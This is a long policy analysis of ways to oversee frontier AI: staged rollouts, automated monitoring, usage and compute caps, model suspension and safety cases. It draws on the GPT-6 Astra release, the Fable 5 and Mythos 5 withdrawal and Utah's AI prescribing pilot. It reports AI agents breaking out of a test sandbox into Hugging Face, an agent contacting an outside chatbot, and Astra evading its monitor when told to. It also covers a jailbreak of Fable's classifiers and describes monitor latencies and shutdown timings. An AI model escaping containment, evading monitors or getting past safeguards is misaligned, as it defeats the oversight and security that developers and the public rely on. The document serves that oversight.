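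A staged rollout is better at finding accidents, unwanted actions by the model and safeguards that block too much than at finding misuse. Evidence about misuse has to come mainly from people who try to break the safeguards, and hours of skilled effort are a better measure of that testing than the number of sessions. The testing has to continue after the last stage. For Astra, OpenAI planned to have a team investigate new jailbreaks around the clock.

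### How GPT-6 Astra reached its users

OpenAI did most of its checks on Astra before any customer could use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, new rounds of internal and external jailbreak testing, and the replay of staff tasks. On 1 September 2026, two days before the launch, the company said a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

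OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of Daybreak organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, and developers using the API, would get the model "in the coming days". Subscribers complained, and within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "messy rollout", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

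On 4 September the head of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, wrote that the rollout had reached Plus subscribers. Notebookcheck found that they could use Astra in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode but needed a Pro plan to use it in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI promised to reset paying users' usage limits for each day they had to wait.

OpenAI's safety announcements for Astra do not describe any check between its release to the Daybreak organisations and its release to subscribers a day later. OpenAI could not have learned much in one day anyway. If the first organisations had run 20,000 sessions without an incident, the incident rate could still have been 1.5 in 10,000, or 1,500 incidents in 10 million sessions. The public was relying on the tests before launch and the blocks built into the public version, and releasing to the Daybreak organisations first added little to that protection.

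Announcing a timetable before the first group had used the model also made it harder to stop the rollout, because paying customers would have seen any delay as a broken promise. A developer can reduce this pressure by publishing the conditions for each expansion of access instead of a date.

By November OpenAI had described a more formal process, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before internal deployment and again before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company reviews alerts from internal use of its most advanced models to see whether their behaviour has changed. This is a useful check before access extends from staff to customers. A regulator could ask for the same review before access extends from one group of customers to the next.

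### Utah's stages for AI prescribing

Utah is running a pilot that reduces physician review as the number of patients grows. On 5 October 2026 the state began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

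Approval in advance stops a bad prescription from reaching the patient, whereas a later review may find it after the patient has started treatment. If the physician finds no mistakes among the first 100 patients, the error rate could still be 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, it could still be 0.6%, or 60 mistakes in the next 10,000 patients. That evidence is a reasonable basis for supervising acne creams less closely, but far too weak for a drug that can kill.

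The weekly sample is better at catching a decline in quality than at protecting individual patients. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and five are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them. Over four weeks the chance rises to about 64%.

Fixed patient numbers make the plan easy to follow and hard to rush. But a system can reach its hundredth patient no matter how many mistakes it makes, so a regulator who copies the plan should also state how many rejected prescriptions would keep the system at the first stage.

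### How OpenAI monitors its models

No company could have people read every session of a widely used model, so heightened monitoring (level 1) has to be mostly automatic. Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored mainly internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover every training run and test in which a model used tools. It changed this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system.

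OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring before people respond: activation classifiers, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. The classifiers are small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment, it produces. They pass possible problems to the later layers, which become more sophisticated and use more computing power at each step. These layers examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole session for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

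OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This is a sensible default because if the teams are unsure or short of staff, the result is lost work instead of a longer incident.

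OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains that once staff or the monitor mark a job for stopping, the servers refuse its next request to run the model. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room itself fails, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. The 35-second limit applies to research, and OpenAI has separate shutdown procedures for the services its customers use.

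On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that should have prevented this. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A faster off switch would have barely shortened that delay. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the job far sooner.

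The two 30-minute limits together allow an hour, in which an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 360 actions. In 35 seconds it can take three or four. An automatic stop or a check before the action is therefore safer than an alert when an action could do serious damage. OpenAI now stops a research job automatically if the monitor detects that the model has reached the internet.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of the models) that it monitors, though the proportion varies widely between tasks. At that rate, a developer that monitors half of its inference needs about 10% more computing power, and one that monitors nearly all of it needs close to 20% more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers and did not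 disclose how much of its computing it monitored. By November, OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external uses. A competitor that skips monitoring saves this expense, which is a good reason for a regulator to require monitoring of every developer.

### False alarms, staffing and privacy

False alarms are more likely to interrupt long tasks. If a monitor wrongly interrupts one action in 10,000, a task with 100 actions has a 1% chance of being interrupted, while one with 5,000 actions has a 39% chance. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitor could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to hacking. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

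Asking the user to review a paused action makes sense when the model may have exceeded its instructions, because the user knows what they asked for. It offers no protection if the user is causing the harm, so developers should send suspected misuse to their own staff for review.

False alarms also increase as a rollout widens. Suppose one session in 10,000 triggers a false alarm that takes a person half an hour to check. Checking them would take 15 hours a week at 300,000 weekly sessions, and 500 hours at 10 million, enough work for more than 12 full-time staff. Before each widening, the developer should confirm that its team can handle the next group's alerts, or the team will miss the 30-minute limit.

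Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five employees after allowing for leave. A company that wanted someone from each of the three teams on duty at all times would need about 15. This is a small expense for OpenAI but a large one for a start-up, which might share an outside service with other developers. Either way, a regulator should ask how long the developer has actually taken to pause after detecting a problem, including on nights and weekends.

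Closer monitoring also exposes more of what users write. A detector that runs while the model generates text doesn't have to store it, but a monitor that assesses a whole session has to keep the earlier parts, possibly for weeks. After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse across accounts. This can reveal an attack that looks harmless in any one account, but it requires examining many innocent people's activity.

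A staged rollout can make monitoring less intrusive over time. The developer can ask a small first group to accept close reading of its sessions, then limit human review to flagged sessions as the evidence improves. Users should know which kind of monitoring applies before they upload a client's files.

### When the monitor finds nothing

If a monitor flags nothing, the model may be behaving well or the monitor may be missing something, as sometimes happened when researchers told Astra to avoid detection. Monitoring also can't undo what a model has already done, such as when OpenAI's model posted results in public. OpenAI treats alignment as its main protection against model misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional one.

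Developers can estimate how much a monitor misses by giving it recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and OpenAI does both. The results should affect the sample size for a rollout. If a monitor catches a share d of incidents, the upper limit after n sessions without an alert is about

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

After 3,000 sessions with no detected incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate is 1 in 1,000 if the monitor catches every incident. For a monitor that catches 80 of 100 test incidents, the limit rises to 1 in 800. But people can only write tests for failures they have thought of, and the monitor may catch a smaller share of other failures. If it catches only 20% of real incidents, the rate could be as high as 1 in 200.

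## Capping use and computing power

Running a model less reduces the harm from incidents that monitoring misses, even if it misses most of them. Usage caps (level 3) can limit how much one user does with a model, how much all its users do together, or how much computing power a developer devotes to a purpose such as AI research. Caps on use reduce misuse and accidents involving an existing model, while caps on a developer's computing power mainly delay more dangerous models.

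### Limits on each user

The large providers already limit individual customers, mostly for reasons other than safety. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models in use, Ansari (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon publish limits, which they use for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed 50 requests a minute on its first tier and 4,000 on its fourth. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to 50% of their weekly allowance on it for a week, then switched them to paid credits. Anthropic gave no safety reason for this cap, and a cap that customers can soon pay to exceed would be a poor safeguard. NVIDIA's safety framework, by contrast, lists request caps, time-based quotas and identity checks on heavy users as ways to reduce risk (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*,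 2025).

A per-user cap works against harms that take many requests, such as mass fraud, distillation, or trying jailbreaks until one works. In the earlier jailbreak example, ten attempts had a 59% chance of success, while three attempts would have a 23% chance. A limit of three hacking requests a day would spread ten attempts over four days, giving investigators time to notice. A cap does nothing about an attacker who needs only one good answer, or who opens more accounts. Eighty accounts on Anthropic's first tier could send as many requests as one on its fourth, so these caps depend on identity checks.

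A developer can also limit how long a model works alone. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to develop its browser attack, so an eight-hour limit would have interrupted it. But a user who could save the work and start a new session would have lost little. Astra could also use up to 64 subagents, which can do 512 agent-hours of work in eight hours. The limit should therefore cover total agent-hours across all of a customer's sessions.

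Caps on computing power per task address a danger that the training thresholds in current law miss. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or tries many answers. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computing power on each task. The cap would also hold back a mathematician with a hard problem, so vetted users should be able to get it raised.

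### Limits on a model's total use

A cap on total use reduces accidents roughly in proportion and keeps the number of alerts low enough for staff to check. At the false-alarm rate in the previous section's example, five full-time staff could cover about 4 million sessions a week. A developer could set the cap there and raise it as the team grows.

Such a cap does not make any single session safer. If one user can cause a catastrophe, halving the number of users at best halves the chance that someone who would cause one is among them. Access also goes to whoever arrives first or pays most, unless the developer reserves some for hospitals and other essential users. The cap limits the developer's own use of the model only if it covers internal deployment.

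### Reserving computing power for customers and safety research

The simplest cap on a developer's computing power limits the size of a single training run, but it would not cover most research computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing and finances, estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed limiting the total computing power each company could use to make its models more capable. A company would have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability work, including training, experiments and any AI systems doing research. Raising the customer minimum to 100% would halt frontier training.

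The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Regulators would then not need to separate safety research from capability research, which is difficult since the two overlap. A company that labeled capability research as safety research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it once the rules seemed to work.

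Some safety research will still make models more capable. The group assumes that this spillover is worth another 5% of computing power, or a fifth of the safety allocation:

effective share for capabilities = 5% + (0.2 × 25%) = 10%

If half the safety work spilled over, the effective share would be 17.5%, so the result depends heavily on a quantity nobody has measured.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Research and training therefore took about 60% of the two combined. Cutting that share to an effective 10% would reduce it sixfold, or somewhat less if the 60% already included much safety research.

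A percentage cap also loosens as companies grow. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that quarterly rate, ten per cent would be about $4 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on research and training in 2025. The cap would set its research budget back by about a year and then let it grow again. A regulator who wants a lasting limit would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute amount.

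### The nine-month rule

The group's alternative would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do or assist with AI research, and would not limit computing power. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait works in the same way but is about one-twentieth as long. A company could still train and sell new models, so the public might get a model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

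Suppose each model can design its successor in two months. Six generations would take a year without the rule. The rule makes each model wait nine months before starting, so six generations would take 66 months. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models would keep working in the meantime.

### How much the rules would slow progress

The AI Futures Project compared the rules using its own forecasting model and the median assumptions of two of its forecasters. It assumed that the minimum shares would begin once AI could fully automate coding. It projects that the nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the minimum shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

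A fixed share cuts research computing by the same factor at every stage, while the loss from using old models depends on how fast new ones improve. If models' research ability doubles every year, a nine-month-old model has 59% of the newest model's ability. If it doubles every three months, the figure is 12.5%, and if it doubles monthly, 0.2%. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should therefore expect a rule requiring old models to hold research back only slightly.

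A modified version of the same forecasting model suggests that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow progress about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, a sixfold cut would slow progress about fourfold (6^0.78 ≈ 4). At that rate, the 18 months the group assumes between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts would become six years. Six years is probably too long, because the estimate assumes that total computing power stays fixed, but companies keep buying more.

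The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Unless China adopted similar rules, the US government would probably have to relax the caps well before the six years were over.

### How auditors would check

Auditors would work inside each company with the same access as a trusted employee. To check the minimum shares, they would confirm that computing reported as customer use served outside customers, and that the safety research was published. For the nine-month rule, they would examine what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. AI systems could do some of this checking, and the auditors could then erase the systems' memory to protect company secrets. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that published its own report in August on pacing AI research, agrees that enforcement within one country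 may need no new technology, only the threat of legal action.

Auditors need access that a company cannot withdraw. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, so the company could narrow it as soon as an audit seemed likely to constrain its training. Another commenter compared this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter.

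Governments that do not trust each other's auditors could measure data centres' power use. In large training runs, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results, and power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using a meter outside a data centre to track this rhythm as it drifts. The simulated meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. That rate would produce about three false alarms per site per day, so a regulator would need to combine readings over longer periods.

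The most effective disguise, which varies the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale experiments, disguised training needed 93–267% more computing power to reach the same result. These results are promising, but the power data were modelled rather than measured in a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

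*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used real measurements to distinguish training from other work on a single chip with 97% accuracy. But the probe took 10 million readings a second, and inspectors are unlikely to get close enough to every chip to take such readings.

Even a perfect training detector could not enforce the 70% minimum, because serving a customer and running an automated AI researcher are both inference. They differ in who receives the output. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could use records of that traffic to check whether answers leave the building, though they would still need to know whether the recipient was a real customer.

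### Ways around the caps

A company could disguise its own research as customer use by paying an outside firm to generate training data with AI and send it back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices. Enforcing the ban would require checking suppliers too, because Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

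Storing data for later is harder to prevent. A company could generate large amounts of training data before the rules begin, or save data while the rules apply and train on it once they end. Auditors could record what data each company holds at the start, and the government could lift the caps gradually to avoid a sudden jump in capability.

Companies could also exploit the definition of their computing power. Suppose a developer has 100 units and uses half to serve customers, while cloud companies use another 50 to run its models for their own customers. The share serving customers is 50% if the regulator excludes the cloud companies' units and 67% if it includes them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may be unable to move the cloud companies' capacity to research, and that Anthropic paid for this capacity while OpenAI, before 2026, did not. Because the purpose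 is to limit research, the regulator should count only computing power that the developer could have used for research.

The nine-month rule may be hard to apply because developers often keep training a model after its first release. Another of the post's readers doubted that anyone could say when training ends. The safest answer is to restart the nine months after any change to the weights, except for safety repairs that auditors approve. The reader also worried that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence about alignment. Selling new models to the public would provide some of that evidence, but it would not show how the models behave when doing AI research.

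### Slowing the least dangerous work

The AI Futures Project developed its proposals in about a week and has doubts about them. Its main objection to a constant share is that most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models can help with safety research. It also prefers a limit on risk because a cap does not reward caution. A company that chose a safer but less efficient design would get the same 5% as everyone else. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, also prefers to require safety cases. He likes the idea of a minimum for safety research but sees obvious problems with defining it.

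Caps have two advantages over risk limits. A government cannot easily use a cap to punish a company it dislikes, because the same percentage applies to every company. It is also easier for an auditor to prove that a company exceeded its cap than to prove that a risk estimate was biased.

The Institute for Progress would wait before imposing limits, to avoid slowing harmless work. Regulators would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and companies would move resources to customers and safety only after crossing a threshold. Progress might still be much faster than today. Waiting is less disruptive if the danger never arrives, but the AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, companies may have passed more dangerous milestones.

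A government could reduce that risk by testing the system early. The AI Futures Project recommends a trial safety minimum of 5–20%, which would fund useful research and give auditors practice. If AI is not yet speeding up research much, the nine-month rule is the better candidate for early adoption, because it would impose little burden at first and tighten automatically if AI began to speed up research more. The 70% minimum for customers would disrupt companies far more, so it makes sense to prepare it now but impose it only once there is good evidence that automated research is accelerating.

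## Suspending a model or a training run, and restoring it

Suspension (level 5) stops one model or training run completely while the developer's other work continues, whereas a cap lets a model or research programme keep running at a lower volume. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models its customers were already using. A month later, OpenAI halted some of its own research after its agents broke into another company's systems. Stopping was quick in both cases, but restarting took weeks, partly because nobody had decided beforehand what evidence would justify it.

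### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that officials had heard about Fable's launch several times beforehand and had not objected. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of the finding on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

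Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a source who said the order was partly a response to suspected use of Mythos by a China-linked group. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations.

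On Friday 12 June, by Anthropic's account, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

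### The dispute over the jailbreak

Officials blamed the company's response more than the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites senior officials who called the controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that one official called the company's attitude reckless. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause in access would have prevented the order.

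Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that weaker models could find them too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, agreed that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that the government took no action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although it could do the same work.

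There was a reason to treat the two models differently. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, the model underlying Fable. Someone who gets a small result from a very capable model may go on to get a large one, whereas GPT-5.5 has less capability to unlock. But testers can check for this by trying the technique on tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic later reported that the technique had not unlocked any ability unique to Mythos.

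Both sides may also be describing the same conversation. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and officials who wanted the model fixed or withdrawn could fairly have taken that as a refusal. Anthropic would have been in a stronger position if it had blocked the disputed requests first and argued about them afterwards.

### Whether a milder measure was available

For Fable, the milder measure was capability gating (level 2). Fable already passed blocked hacking requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have sent Opus 4.8 every request to find or fix security flaws while it trained a better classifier. Programmers would have had worse help with some of their work, but everyone else could have kept using Fable normally. A temporary block can be crude because it only has to last until the better classifier is ready.

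The jailbreak was no reason to withdraw Mythos, because Anthropic's partners were using it without the hacking classifiers and had nothing to bypass. The worry with Mythos was who had access, and the fitting response was to remove doubtful organisations from the list. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly done this for one telecommunications firm when the government asked. The order instead cut off everyone, including American defenders.

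In the invented example from the section on thresholds, gating costs $20 million a week and suspension $150 million. At those rates, Fable's roughly 18 days offline would have cost about $390 million, and gating for the same period about $50 million. Suspension would have been worth the extra cost only if the weekly risk of a $50 billion attack was above 0.74%. A jailbreak that unlocks only what weaker models already offer adds almost nothing to that risk.

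Officials did not know on 12 June that the jailbreak was minor, and they had good reason not to rely on the developer's word. It would have been defensible to suspend Fable for a day or two while government testers tried the same prompts on weaker models. Anthropic had already run a similar comparison by that evening, so testers could probably have repeated it over the weekend.

### What brought the models back

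Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic eventually met a much narrower standard, with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique almost every time.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the finding supports lifting the order, but it also suggests that the original safeguards did not justify a suspension.

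On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first, which makes sense because its users were known and vetted.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much vaguer aim than fixing a jailbreak. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, commit staff and computing power to joint research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. These promises are useful, but most have little to do with the reported defect. A government has a reason to prolong a suspension if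 it can ask for anything before lifting it.

The harm spread well beyond Anthropic, which said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable, and several European politicians argued that their countries needed AI that the US government could not switch off. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the valuations of both Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might become less open with the government. That loss of openness could be the most lasting harm, because regulators depend on people reporting jailbreaks.

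### How OpenAI halted its own research

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on a cybersecurity test in a closed environment. While trying to obtain the answers, they used a previously unknown bug to get out, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face and four unnamed services.

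OpenAI did not notice the intrusion while it was happening, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It therefore had to improve its monitoring as well as its containment. Over the following weeks, it stopped several kinds of work.

| What stopped | When | Why | What OpenAI required before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Immediately after the break-in | The break-in | A separate decision on each workload, with changes where needed |
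| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | For two weeks, before 18 August | The break-in and early evidence about Astra | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | From 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | A move to environments that met the rules |
| The largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 18 August | The break-in and early evidence about Astra | Evidence of good behaviour and working safeguards from smaller runs |

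Astra played no part in the break-in, so the two warnings were separate, and together they justified a stronger response than either did alone. The break-in showed that existing models could escape, and Astra's test results suggested that the next model would be better at escaping. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, but the company acted before confirming that rating. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

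OpenAI's response was more selective than the order against Anthropic. It kept its released models in service, fairly quickly restored a limited and more secure way of running code, and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Starting with safety work makes sense because the company needed that research to decide whether the other work could restart.

Some of the conditions were also much easier to check than others. An auditor can see whether a workload runs in an isolated environment, but it is harder to judge when smaller runs have produced enough evidence of good behaviour to justify the largest one. OpenAI's August announcement gave no threshold for that evidence, and OpenAI itself decided whether it had met its conditions.

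OpenAI reported that the halts caused great cost and delays to its frontier research, and in November it added that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic did not pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary.

Some research workloads and smaller training runs had resumed by 18 August, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. On 29 September, 凤凰网 reported that the company had announced a pause in training its latest model after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described resuming frontier training with stronger defences, in offline environments with several layers of isolation. 日本時事新聞 reported in November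 that OpenAI was still keeping training offline.

### A safety case before training continues

Under OpenAI's proposal of 28 September, developers would aim to write a safety case before continuing a frontier training run, instead of waiting for an incident to stop it. A safety case states the activity it covers and the level of safety it claims, then gives the evidence and the argument connecting that evidence to the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy.

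According to 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's guidelines require the argument to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers would look for training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. For containment, they would keep attacking their own defences and store records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter. For monitoring, they would set a deadline for acknowledging urgent alerts, and the run would stop automatically if nobody met it.

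Suppose a run consists of 10 million tasks and the model tries to escape in one out of 10,000, or 1,000 times in total. If containment stops all but one in 1,000 attempts, the developer should expect one escape. If the monitor catches 80% of escapes in time, the expected number of missed escapes is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 18%. The developer would have to argue in its safety case that this risk is acceptable, or improve one of the three rates.

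The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that attempts are independent. An agent that finds a hole in the containment may be able to use it again or tell other agents about it. In the example, all the remaining attempts might then succeed, and the monitor would miss a fifth of them. A good safety case should therefore show both that escapes are rare and that the developer can close a hole or stop the run after the first escape.

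After the training team writes its case, a colleague looks for gaps in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run. If each of three reviewers had an independent 70% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 97% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the reviewers work for the same company and read the same documents. OpenAI would also let auditors check the case but would not give them a veto.

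The developer would have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if new evidence, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. 凤凰网 adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to produce training data or grade other models. Suspending a model does not remove its influence on models that have already learned from its output.

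*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. A training run is hard to fit to that description because the system changes during the run. Evidence about a model in its first week may not apply in its fifth. The developer should therefore make the case at the start and renew it whenever the model's abilities have grown by a set amount. The rule should also cover testing, because the break-in happened during an evaluation and a requirement limited to training runs would not have prevented it.

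### A procedure for stepping down

Whoever suspends a model or a training run should write down, on the same day if possible, what would end the suspension. The examples below show what such an order might have looked like in each of the two cases.

| What to state | Fable 5, on 12 June | OpenAI's largest planned run, in August |
|---|---|---|
| The defect | A technique that gets Fable to find software flaws despite its classifiers | Agents can leave a closed environment without anyone noticing |
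| The test | At most 20 successes in 3,000 automated attempts with the technique and variations on it | Testers with a fixed budget cannot get out, and monitors catch a stated share of simulated escapes |
| Who verifies it | CAISI | An outside assessor with the same access as staff |
| Interim access | Mythos for vetted defenders, Opus 4.8 for everyone else | Safety research and smaller runs |
| Review | The order lapses after seven days unless officials renew it with reasons | The hold continues, but the reviewers must answer a request to resume within 14 days |

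If an order names the defect, the developer knows what to fix. Officials did not explain their security concern in the June order, so Anthropic had to guess at it from conversations and a report it believed was the basis for the order. If the details are secret, officials can share them with a few employees who have security clearances. Each defect also needs its own order. Separate orders for Fable's jailbreak and the concern about Mythos's foreign users would have let each restriction end when its problem was resolved.

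The pass mark should be one that a good fix will usually meet. If 300 attempts to get past a classifier all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that it blocks at least 99% of such attempts. But a classifier that blocks 99.5% would pass that test only 22% of the time. With 3,000 attempts and up to 20 successes allowed, it would pass about 92% of the time, while one that blocks only 99% would pass less than 4% of the time. The larger test takes little effort when software makes the attempts. The developer should also report how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks, because a classifier could pass by blocking nearly everything.

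The developer should supply the evidence, but an outside party that doesn't profit from the model or a competitor's should check it. Amazon was a valuable source of the original report, but it would have been a poor judge of the repair because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors. A government laboratory is a better choice, as long as the officials who issued the order don't write its conclusions.

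During a suspension, people should get interim access if their losing the model would cause harm, but only for uses that the defect doesn't make dangerous. American defenders waited two weeks for access to Mythos, even though the government could have exempted them in the original order. When a training run is halted, the researchers working on the repair should get similar access.

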